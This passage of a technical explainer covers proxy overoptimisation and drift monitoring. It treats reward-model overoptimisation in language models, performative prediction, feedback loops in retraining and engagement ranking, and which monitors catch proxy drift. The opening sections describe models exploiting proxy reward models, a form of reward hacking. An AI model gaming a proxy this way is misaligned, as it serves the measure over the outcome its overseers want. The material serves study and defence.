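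The curves describe averages over many questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to one small proxy was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones.

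Divergence is an imperfect measure of optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning diverges far more than best-of-n for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare methods. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors have heavy tails, a model can raise its average proxy reward without limit at almost no divergence, by very occasionally producing an answer that the proxy greatly overrates. They searched for such answers in one reward model and found none that gave a large gain at low divergence. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

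Gao and colleagues could find the peak because the gold model rated every answer. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI cannot find this peak in advance because nobody can write down the true goal. They also argue that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default. Their argument rests on the theory of tails rather than on measurements. It applies less to a help desk, which can try several levels of optimisation pressure and count the lasting repairs after 60 days.

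### How preference data limit the gain

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how much extra training data helps. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the developer learns about them only through M comparisons between pairs. If K is the divergence allowed and p is the share of answers that suit a given question, the average gain over the original model satisfies

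gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit how far optimisation can help, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Once the divergence reaches about log(pM), the data provide no more information to guide further optimisation.

The useful amount of divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in the data, so ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats. If every answer suited every question (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by only 37%. For best-of-n, the number of answers worth sampling can grow at most in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues can guarantee continued gains only up to about the square root of the number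 of comparisons.

Their theory explains why the true reward levels off, but not why it falls. In the construction that comes close to the ceiling, the proxy is the expected true reward given all the comparisons, which is the ideal form of Smith and Winkler's Bayesian correction. Optimising this proxy harder cannot lower the average true reward. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from differences between real scorers and this ideal, such as giving confident ratings to unfamiliar answers.

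To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The results were similar when noise made about a third of the labels differ from the gold model's.

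A curve based on log M did almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. These experiments support the predicted height of the peak, but Aouad and colleagues did not fit its location, so only the theory supports the rule for how much divergence is safe. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

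### Choosing among a few fixed options

The help desk can apply less optimisation pressure than a language model because it chooses between only two teams, while a language model can write an almost unlimited variety of answers. Always picking one of s options diverges from random choice by at most log s nats, which is 0.69 for two teams and 1.61 for Thumbtack's five notifications. The example curve peaked at 4 nats, which would take about 55 options. This comparison is rough because the curve's coefficients are illustrative and divergence means different things in different systems.

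Heavy tails also matter less. Kwa and colleagues note that a distribution over a finite set is bounded, so it cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Even if a scorer hugely overrates Team A, the desk gets nothing worse than Team A's repairs.

However, a wrong ranking can do harm even under low pressure. In best-of-n sampling, many of the errors differ from one answer to the next. A scorer trained on same-day closure repeatedly overrates Team A, so its error doesn't average out over 1,000 requests a day. At the teams' earlier success rates, every 100 requests moved from Team B to Team A result in 15 fewer lasting repairs. Lasting repairs fall as soon as requests start to move, so there is no initial improvement and no peak at which the desk could stop.

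The optimiser's curse also applies here, but in a milder form. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original figures, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If one team is clearly better, noise rarely changes the choice. The effect grows again when the desk divides its records into small groups. Suppose both teams permanently fix 62.5% of cases of a certain rare fault, and the desk has 50 matured cases from each. The team with the better record will appear, on average, about 4 percentage points better than it is, and the desk will make a similar mistake for every other rare fault.

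The number of options is also the wrong measure of selection strength when the scorer ranks cases against one another. The hospital programme had only two options for each patient, extra care or none, but it automatically admitted the top 3% of tens of thousands of patients. In the model with normal errors, that selects about as strongly as taking the best of 50. Large errors then have many chances to reach the top, so results from best-of-n sampling are more relevant here than to the help desk.

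Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model applies to the choice between two teams only once the teams change their habits in response, because choosing a team does not by itself shift effort from one goal to another. A technician has a fixed number of minutes in a day, so if requests go to whoever closes them fastest, time spent testing a repair counts against the technician. The set of options can also grow. If Thumbtack stopped choosing among a few familiar messages and instead sent the highest-scoring of 1,000 new notifications written by a language model each week, the rare message that the scorer badly overrates would have a good chance of being sent.

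## Retraining on the results of the scorer's own decisions

Each version of a scorer that makes decisions selects the training data for the next, which is another form of the selective labels problem. If the help desk's scorer favours Team A, most new records describe Team A's work. The next scorer then has little data on Team B and carries over any errors in the early signal.

### Nine weeks at the help desk

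Suppose the desk starts by sending half its requests to each team. Every week it retrains the scorer on same-day closures and moves another 5% of all requests to the team that the new scorer rates higher. The teams' success rates stay the same as in the trial period, so the scorer rates Team A higher every week.

| Retrainings | Team A's share | Closed the same day | Will still be fixed after 60 days | Latest 60-day result the desk has |
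|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 62.5% | none |
| 3 | 65% | 73% | 60.25% | none |
| 6 | 80% | 76% | 58% | none |
| 9 | 95% | 79% | 55.75% | 62.5% |

The ninth retraining falls on day 63, just after the first 60-day outcomes arrive. Those outcomes come from the first few days, when the teams still shared the work equally, and they show 62.5% of repairs holding. The desk also sees that same-day closures have risen for nine weeks. For the requests now coming in, 55.75% of repairs will hold, but the desk will not see this for another two months. By day 63, it already has about 1,890 fewer lasting repairs than an even split would have given.

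The error here exists without retraining, because Team A really does close more requests the same day. Each weekly retraining confirms the error on increasingly unbalanced data. Team B's records fall from 500 a day to 50, so if Team B changed its methods, the desk would need ten times as long to collect the same number of cases. A true feedback loop can also increase the error. When a machine that Team A restarted fails again, the employee sends in a new request, and another restart gives Team A a second same-day closure.

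Groups of users can lose out in a similar way. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how people whose tastes a recommender predicts badly get less relevant suggestions and engage less, which leaves the system with less data to improve its predictions for them.

### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the thing it predicts. A bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. They measure a model by its performative risk, which is its average loss on the data that its own use brings about:

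PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ for the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes once the model is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its use produces, so that retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data its own use would produce.

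Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to a bank with two kinds of borrower. If the score had no influence, strong borrowers would repay 70% of the time and weak ones 30%. The bank predicts a repayment rate of 50% + θ for strong borrowers and 50% − θ for weak ones. Its interest rates then raise actual repayment by 0.2θ for strong borrowers and lower it by 0.2θ for weak ones.

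The first model predicts that 70% of strong borrowers will repay, but 74% do. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where it matches the repayment rate. In general, if μ is the repayment rate's gap from 50% without the prediction's influence, and ε is the strength of that influence, then the predicted gap θ is stable at μ/(1 − ε) and optimal at μ/(1 − 2ε).

The optimal model predicts that 83.3% of strong borrowers will repay, but only 76.7% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes less uncertain. It also lowers the actual repayment rate of weak borrowers from 25% to 23.3%. A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore cause some defaults in order to predict defaults better. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner,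 2023) distinguishes this *steering* of people from *learning* about them.

Neither definition refers to anyone's welfare or to any outcome other than the label in the loss. Sending every request to Team A is stable for the help desk, even though it produces the fewest lasting repairs, because the new records would give the desk no reason to change the ranking.

A developer can test a model for stability by retraining it on the data it produced. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that optimality is much harder to certify, because it depends on the data that every other possible model would have produced.

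Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. Under related conditions, they prove a limit on the distance between stable and optimal points, but this limit can be too loose to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the only stable point is the worst possible model.

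In one version of their problem, using model θ produces the data value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. If the developer starts at θ = 1, the best model for the resulting data is θ = 0.75. Retraining on the data from that model gives 0.56, and θ continues towards zero. Each new model is the best response to the latest data, but the performative risk, −0.25θ², rises from −0.25 towards its maximum of zero.

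### Can retraining correct itself?

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a reason for optimism. In his main example, a video's watch time depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently the platform displays it, which in turn depends on the current prediction:

expected outcome = αf*(x) + βf(x)

Here f* is the *stable signal*, such as quality, which doesn't depend on the model, and f is the model in use. Each retraining adds the stable signal again, while the first model's errors carry over only through the second term. If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit unless the platform rescales them to a fixed overall size each time. Hardt proves that with this rescaling, the ranking approaches the ranking by quality, however strong the model's positive influence, unless the first model was the exact opposite of f*.

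Convergence can be slow. If display accounts for 90% of the outcome and quality for 10%, each retraining removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, measured as the tangent of half the angle between the model and the stable signal. Removing 90% of the error could take up to 22 retrainings, or about five months for a platform that retrains weekly.

The stable signal depends on the label the developer trains on. When that label is same-day closure, the signal is each team's speed, so the help desk's retraining would reliably converge on the wrong team. The proof also requires every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, and a desk that sends everything to Team A breaks this condition.

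The ranking can also be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some items than for others. Hardt's formula for this case gives a long-run prediction of s/(1 − β), where s is the item's stable component and β is the strength of the feedback. Take a documentary with s = 1.0 and a celebrity clip with s = 0.8. If prominent display has the same effect on both (β = 0.5), their predictions settle at 2.0 and 1.6. If the effect on the documentary is weaker (β = 0.2), they settle at 1.25 and 1.6, and the clip ranks first.

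A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) began with an unbiased recommender whose decisions raised or lowered the probability of a positive outcome by 20%. After about 10,000 steps of retraining, its estimates of people's underlying interest had settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other. By then the model was predicting the recorded outcomes, which its own decisions had shifted, so testing it against those outcomes would not have revealed the error.

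MusicLab, an older experiment with real people, found that popularity can reinforce itself even without a learned scorer. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) summarises the experiment. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, which the site ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs dominated, different songs did well in otherwise identical runs, and quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted popularity poorly. Hardt's main results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the early luck that can decide which items become popular.

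### When borrowers respond to the formula

People can also change the information a score uses. Gamba and Hennessy's *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* models a lender that predicts repayment from one financial measure x, such as a company's assets relative to its debt. The true probability of repayment is F(a + bx), where F is a standard curve such as the logistic. The lender estimates a and b from past borrowers who had no reason to manipulate x, then announces the formula and uses it to set interest rates. New borrowers can report a higher x at a private cost, and they do so if they would save more than that in interest. Weak borrowers have the most to gain, because raising a low score reduces the interest rate more than raising a high score by the same amount.

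The main result is a qualified version of Goodhart's law. Refitting the formula on the new reports lowers the intercept a, the slope b, or both if x had predictive power in the clean data, and otherwise leaves the estimates unchanged.

In one of Gamba and Hennessy's numerical settings, F is a straight line, a is 0.5, b is up to 0.25, and a manipulator can add 0.2 to x. At the highest slope, manipulation raises the predicted probability of repayment by 5 percentage points. If every borrower manipulated, the lender could lower the intercept to 0.45 and predict as well as before. But if only some do, an honest borrower with x = 1.0 and a manipulator with a true x of 0.8 submit the same figure. They then get the same prediction whatever the intercept and slope, although the honest borrower has a 75% chance of repaying and the manipulator 70%.

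A lender can keep refitting until it reaches a stable point, where the announced formula matches the one it would estimate from borrowers who are responding to it. If manipulation is all-or-nothing, a single refit comes close to this point in Gamba and Hennessy's calculations, and reaches it exactly if manipulation is cheap enough for everyone. If borrowers can manipulate their figures by any amount, at a cost that rises with the amount, one refit can leave the formula far from the stable point when x is a strong predictor, so the lender should keep refitting.

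The lender can also predict how borrowers will respond and choose the formula accordingly. When manipulation costs rise gradually, this gives almost the same formula as repeated refitting. When manipulation is all-or-nothing, the best formula gives a weak predictor less weight, so that few borrowers manipulate it, but gives a strong predictor more weight, so that nearly all of them do, and corrects for this with a lower intercept.

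Hennessy and Goodhart, whose model covers linear predictions more generally, show that the intercept should fall if the cost of manipulation depends on the absolute size of the change, and the weights should fall if it depends on the percentage change. When the cost rises with the square of the absolute change, the inflation each weight causes rises with the square of that weight, so halving a weight removes three-quarters of its inflation.

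Both analyses are theoretical, and neither tests its corrections on real borrowers. Refitting works in Gamba and Hennessy's model because the lender eventually observes who repaid. The help desk refits on same-day closures, which its teams can alter directly, so refitting on that label would never reveal that a team had started closing unfinished jobs.

### What happened when platforms ranked by engagement

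*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, May 2026) describes a ranking system that was supposed to surface relevant and useful content but learned from clicks and other quick reactions. Clicks rose and the model's AUC stayed stable, while retention and session quality declined. The system showed more sensational and repetitive items, people reacted to them, and the next round of training reinforced the pattern. The team took several weeks to detect the problem, through a fall in retention, internal reviews and a check that found heavily clicked items did not have high long-term value.

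Another system in Pandey's account came to show only a few kinds of content while its AUC stayed above 0.85. Click rates were flat, but people scrolled less deeply and abandoned sessions more often. The problem took one to two weeks to detect, and an audit of the variety of content in each session confirmed the cause. Pandey, a single independent author, does not name the companies, gives no figures for the declines and had no control group. The feedback loop is plausible, but other changes on the platforms might have contributed to the declines.

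A randomised experiment at Spotify supports part of it. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that more personalised recommendations increased listening but reduced the variety of what each user consumed. The recommendations also changed what people looked for on their own, so they affected data that the recommender had not directly produced.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed in a pre-registered audit. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. This is good evidence of a gap between engagement and what people say they want, though it doesn't show that retraining widened the gap.

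The closest controlled parallel to Pandey's account is a Facebook experiment that gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes the results, drawing on internal documents and later reporting. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

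Still, Cunningham and colleagues, who held a workshop with staff from seven platforms, found strong evidence that ranking by engagement increases retention compared with chronological feeds, and that the difference lasts for months or years. When Facebook and Instagram gave users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These comparisons make pure engagement ranking look better than it is, because the platforms' normal ranking formulas also include many terms for quality. They also measure only the effect on viewers, so they would miss a gradual change in what creators produce.

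More recent experiments have had mixed results. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) re-ranked people's feeds to try to reduce polarisation. Active time fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X, so a platform's own ranking doesn't always maximise even the time people spend there. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X in which moving users from a chronological to a curated feed raised engagement and shifted their political opinions. Moving users the other way had no comparable effect, so switching off a ranking may not undo its effects.

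None of these experiments isolates the effect of retraining. To isolate it, a platform would have to give one random group a scorer that keeps learning from its own recommendations and another group the same scorer trained on randomly chosen recommendations, then compare retention. The comparison would have to wait months because the effects of ranking changes can build slowly. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a paper on industry practice, reports that the effect of a ranking change on a social network's daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. Industry participants also said that after the first few days of an experiment, effects commonly change in size rather than direction.

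## Warning signs while outcomes are still pending

While the help desk waits for a request's outcome, it has a record of the request's text, the scorer's ratings of the two teams, which team did the work and what happened in the first few days. A monitor is a calculation the desk repeats on such records to look for trouble before the outcomes arrive.

### Why the usual dashboard looks healthy

Developers often watch the proxy itself, the scorer's accuracy on its own training labels, and the KL divergence between new and old decisions. None of these would have worried the help desk during its nine weeks of retraining, when it moved requests to Team A until the team had 95% of them:

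| | Start | After nine retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed the same day | 70% | 79% |
| Accuracy at predicting same-day closure | 70% | 79% |
| KL divergence from an even split | 0 | 0.49 nats |
| Will still be fixed after 60 days | 62.5% | 55.75% |

The accuracy figures assume a crude scorer whose only input is the team handling the request. It always predicts same-day closure, because both teams close more than half their requests that day, and its accuracy rises as work moves to the quicker team. A better scorer would have the same weakness, since accuracy on proxy labels measures only how well a scorer predicts the proxy.

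KL divergence measures how far decisions have moved, but not whether the move helped. If the desk had sent 95% of requests to Team B, the divergence would also have been 0.49 nats, and the share of lasting repairs would have risen to 69.25%. A cap on divergence limits the harm only loosely. If each option performs as before, a divergence of K nats can change the success rate by at most √(K/2). This bound allows a fall of 7 percentage points at 0.01 nats and about 50 points at 0.49 nats.

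*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line mistake in TRL, an open-source library for training language models. The mistake replaced a separate ratio for each token (a word or part of one) with an average over the whole answer. The training loss went down normally, and a contributor found the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification. The fault was in the code rather than in a proxy, but the loss curve was just as unhelpful for detecting it.

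### Changes in the incoming requests and scores

The population stability index (PSI) measures how much the mix of cases has changed since a reference period:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

Here q is a category's share in the reference period and p is its share now. Suppose the help desk starts to receive more laptop faults:

| Kind of request | Before (q) | Now (p) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
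| Password | 50% | 35% | 0.05 |
| Printer | 30% | 25% | 0.01 |
| Laptop | 20% | 40% | 0.14 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

Financial firms commonly treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a sign of a significant shift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that this threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate. The desk can also calculate PSI for the scores after sorting them into bands.

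The population stability index (PSI) can detect new equipment or a broken request form within a day, but not proxy drift. Its false alarms usually come from harmless changes, such as an increase in laptop faults that the scorer handles well.

Other distribution monitors also raise many false alarms. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested monitors on 14 data sets in which the cases had changed. They counted a change as harmful if it lowered a model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Maximum mean discrepancy, a widely used distance measure, raised the alarm in at least 91% of trials on six of the seven harmful changes, but also in every trial on five of the seven harmless ones.

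Larger samples take longer to collect, but they make real changes easier to detect, as *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found for satellite and aerial images.

### Which options and cases the scorer selects

A scorer that increasingly favours a few options leaves a trace in the variety of its choices. The normalised entropy of those choices is

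H = −Σ p ln p / ln K

where p is the share of cases that each option receives and K is the number of options. It equals 1 when all options get equal shares and 0 when one option gets everything. In the nine-week example, it falls from 1 to 0.93 after three retrainings, 0.72 after six and 0.29 after nine. With two teams, the desk could just watch Team A's share, but entropy is convenient when there are hundreds of options.

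When entropy is normalised by dividing by ln K, K should be the number of options available, not the number still in use. Pandey simulated five weeks in which a recommender's output shrank from 20 categories to 3. The normalised entropy fell only from 0.97 to 0.87, because the calculation counted only the categories still in use. Dividing by ln 20 throughout would have given about 0.32 in the last week. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, but Pandey had fixed it there, so the simulation is not evidence that variety falls before accuracy does. Bajaj nevertheless cites it as empirical data.

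Low entropy is a false alarm if the favoured option really is better. Sending 95% of requests to Team B would lower entropy just as much as sending them to Team A.

An even split can also hide bad matching of requests to teams. At the success rates used earlier for easy and hard requests, giving Team A the 500 easy requests and Team B the 500 hard ones produces 650 lasting repairs, while swapping them produces 600. The entropy is 1 either way, so the desk should also track the kinds and lengths of request that each team receives. A system that picks the best of several drafts can compare the length of the chosen drafts with the average length of all drafts. If the gap grows with each retraining, the scorer may be relying more on length, and someone should read a sample to see whether the longer drafts are better.

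### Disagreement between scorers

The desk can train two scorers independently, for example on different samples and with different types of model, and count how often they choose different teams. Rising disagreement suggests that requests have become unfamiliar, or that one scorer relies on a shortcut that the other did not learn. Solozobov expects fewer false alarms than from input monitors, because the two models should still agree after a harmless change. A common false alarm is a near tie, where a tiny difference in scores changes the choice but hardly affects the result. Counting only disagreements with a large difference in score avoids most of these.

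Disagreement between scorers cannot reveal an error they share. Two scorers trained on same-day closure will both score Team A higher, even if their designs are very different. A second scorer trained on another signal, such as whether the employee contacts the desk again within a week, would be more likely to reveal the problem.

Nguyen and colleagues obtain a similar warning from a single model. They briefly retrain its final layers to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while still getting a set of familiar, labelled cases right. When the new cases resemble the familiar ones, these two aims conflict and the loss on the familiar cases stays high. The loss falls when the new cases are different, because both aims are then easier to meet. The method flags a batch when the loss is lower than in 95% of trial runs on ordinary batches.

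The method was tested on two models, and these results are from the better one for each data set. A developer could not know in advance which model that would be. The method detected six of the seven harmful changes in at least 99% of trials and the seventh in 71%. It raised no alarm in at least 92% of trials on four of the seven harmless changes, but in 8% or fewer on two others.

A test with one model and fixed settings is more realistic. On average, the method detected 80% of harmful changes and raised no alarm for 50% of harmless ones. When an alarm also required a drop in the model's confidence, the method correctly ignored 83% of harmless changes and still detected 77% of harmful ones. But this added requirement would suppress true alarms when the model is confidently wrong.

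### Early signs kept out of training

Repairs that fail within 60 days often fail much sooner. Suppose employees return within a week after 40% of failed repairs. Since 45% of Team A's repairs fail and 30% of Team B's, employees will return within a week after 18% of Team A's requests and 12% of Team B's. Each team handles about 3,500 requests in the first week, so this gap of 6 percentage points is about seven times its standard error. The desk could therefore see the problem by day 14, more than six weeks before the first 60-day outcomes.

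The desk would have to compare the teams to see this so soon, because the overall return rate rises only from 15% to 15.9% after three retrainings, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation. The comparison is fair only while both teams receive similar requests. Once the scorer sends them different work, the desk has to compare them within each kind of request.

This monitor misses slow failures and employees who give up without complaining. It can raise a false alarm when an unrelated outage prompts people to contact the desk again. The desk should keep the return rate out of training and bonuses, because teams could lower it by telling employees to wait another week before getting in touch.

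Solozobov suggests other signs of this kind, such as complaints and decisions that staff override, but does not test them. Changes in staffing or policy can also affect these signs. Another suggestion is to estimate the final failure rate from the failures reported so far. This works only if people keep reporting at the usual speed, because slower reporting looks like better repairs.

Early outcomes also have the selective labels problem if the scorer's decisions determine which ones arrive. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that simple accuracy computed from such cases is invalid.

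### Altered copies of live requests

A developer who runs matched-pair tests before deployment can keep running them afterwards. Each day, the help desk could copy 200 live requests, add a greeting and some repetition to each copy, and score both versions without letting the copies affect the routing. If the chosen team differs between the two versions in 2% of pairs one month and 10% the next, retraining has probably made the scorer more sensitive to length.

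Pandey describes an access-control service that returned different results for the same request depending on whether it came through the user interface or directly from another program. Each channel looked acceptable by itself, and the team found the inconsistency only by sending matching requests through both.

Developers can also check whether a feature that supposedly explains a score affects it. In Pandey's simulated risk scorer, an explanation tool ranked geography first, but blanking out geography changed the prediction by only 0.036, compared with 0.451 for the speed of a customer's transactions.

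These tests raise a false alarm when an edit changes the meaning of a request. They do not detect wrong training labels, because a scorer that always ranks Team A first will do so for both versions of the request.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy from its own probabilities. They require the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the repairs it gives a 90% chance of lasting do last. The help desk's scorer predicts same-day closure, so the desk would first have to use matured records to convert its scores into probabilities of a lasting repair. If the desk calibrated the scores to same-day closure instead, the methods would only estimate something it already learns every evening.

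*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea. If a repair has probability p of lasting, a prediction that it will last is right with probability p, and a prediction that it will fail is right with probability 1 − p. Averaging these probabilities over all predictions gives the expected accuracy. Averaging p over only the repairs predicted to last gives the expected precision, which is the expected share of those repairs that do last.

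Suppose the desk predicts success for 1,000 repairs, some with a 90% chance of lasting and the others with 60%:

| | Repairs rated 90% | Repairs rated 60% | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 600 | 400 | 78% | 78% |
| Input drift: more difficult requests | 300 | 700 | 69% | 69% |
| Proxy drift: success falls by 20 points at each rating | 600 | 400 | 78% | 58% |

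When input drift changes the mix of requests, the estimate changes with it, because the ratings still mean what they did before. Proxy drift leaves the requests and scores unchanged, so the estimate stays at 78% while true accuracy falls.

Input drift can also make scores less well calibrated. Suppose two-thirds of the repairs rated 90% really have a 95% chance of lasting and the rest have an 80% chance. If drift reverses those proportions, only 85% of repairs with that rating will last. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) correct for this by training a classifier to tell new cases from old ones. The method uses the classifier's output to give more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones, then recalibrates the scores. In the example, the 80% repairs would count double and the 95% repairs half, which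 gives the correct 85%.

In tests on 959 combinations of models and US census data, the method's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.97 standard errors, compared with 1.08 without reweighting and 1.62 when assuming that accuracy had not changed. Chance variation alone would produce an error of about 0.8. The method cannot correct for new cases that resemble none of the old ones.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the version without reweighting on eight public data sets. When the cases came from the same source as the training data, the average error in estimated accuracy was less than half a percentage point. After the cases changed, the average error ranged from 0.05 to 6.2 points on seven of the data sets. On the eighth, from the tutoring platform ASSISTments, true accuracy was 58.6% but the estimate was about 90%. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning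 Models* (2026) reports that confidence-based estimates also generalise poorly to imbalanced classes, which is a problem when outcomes are rare.

Every calculation on unlabelled data relies on an assumption about the drift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) explains that the same old records and new inputs can be consistent with different error rates, depending on what kind of change has occurred. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes training a second model to predict the scorer's errors, but that model has the same problem because it also learns from old cases.

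A few true labels would help. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small labelled sample with many predicted labels and guarantees a limit on false alarms. But the help desk's newest labels describe repairs from 60 days ago, so they can't be used to measure the error in today's predictions.

### Tests in which only the relation changed

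Nguyen and colleagues simulated proxy drift on ten data sets by reassigning the true labels while leaving the inputs alone. This changed the relation between inputs and outcomes and cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of the data sets, their monitor's AUC for telling altered batches from ordinary ones was within 0.03 of its value when nothing had changed. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because the sampling procedure had slightly altered the inputs.

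Solozobov tested three monitors together, covering inputs, scores and the model's uncertainty, on 590,540 online transactions. When he added noise to the inputs, the monitors responded in all five 30-day periods. That result is somewhat optimistic, because he judged detection against an unaltered copy of the same transactions, which a live system would not have. When he only relabelled fraud as legitimate, the monitors responded in none of the periods. This was certain in advance, because relabelling did not change the data they received.

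Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, used a survey of technology workers to simulate a classifier that predicts who will seek mental-health treatment. They weakened the link between how much a condition interferes with someone's work and whether that person seeks treatment, in 20 small steps. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. One monitor produced no alarms, while another, which checked 22 inputs separately, produced alarms at 14 of the 21 measurements, starting before precision had clearly fallen. Lafrance and colleagues attribute these alarms to sampling noise.

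A check against true labels first raised an alarm at step 6 when labels arrived immediately, and at step 10 when they took a week. With a one-month delay, the alarm would have come at step 24, after the simulation had ended.

Such simulations can also show, before deployment, which link the classifier depends on most. Weakening this link by about a third reduced precision to below 0.7, while weakening each of four other links by up to half did not. A developer with few true outcomes could use those outcomes to check that link.

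To detect proxy drift, a monitor needs some information about what happened after the decision. Of the monitors below, only the early signs provide it, and they cover only the failures that appear quickly:

| Monitor | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy average and accuracy on proxy labels | A scorer that no longer predicts or raises the proxy | A proxy that no longer matches the outcome |
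| KL divergence | How far decisions have moved | Whether the move helped |
| Input and score distributions | New kinds of case, faulty inputs | Worse results on familiar cases |
| Variety and make-up of selected cases | Growing reliance on a few options or features | Whether the favoured options are better |
| Disagreement between scorers | Unfamiliar cases, shortcuts that only one scorer learned | Errors that the scorers share |
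| Early signs kept out of training | Failures that appear quickly | Slow or unreported failures |
| Altered copies of live requests | Dependence on wording, length or channel | A wrong training label |
| Accuracy estimated from calibrated probabilities | Losses caused by input drift | Losses caused by proxy drift |

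## Confirming the failure with matured outcomes

Early monitors can only give the help desk reason to suspect that the scorer has made repairs worse. To confirm it, the desk has to count the repairs that lasted and compare them with what other routing would have produced, so it needs some requests that the scorer did not route.

### The procedure

1. Each day, the desk picks 5% of its requests at random and sends each of these 50 to Team A or Team B by coin toss. This is the random slice. The scorer routes the other 950.
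2. The desk groups all requests by the date of the routing decision.
3. It waits until every request in a group is 60 days old.
4. It compares the share of lasting repairs among the scorer's requests with the share in the slice.
5. It repeats the option-level check on the slice, to see whether the team with more same-day closures also has more lasting repairs.

The second and third steps matter because failures become known before successes. A repair can fail on day 3, but it can't count as a success until day 60. Suppose, as before, that 40% of failures come to light within a week. On day 67, the slice contains 350 matured requests, of which about 219 have stayed fixed. If the desk added every younger request whose result it already knew, it would add at least 400 failures and no successes, and the slice's success rate would appear below 30% instead of 62.5%.

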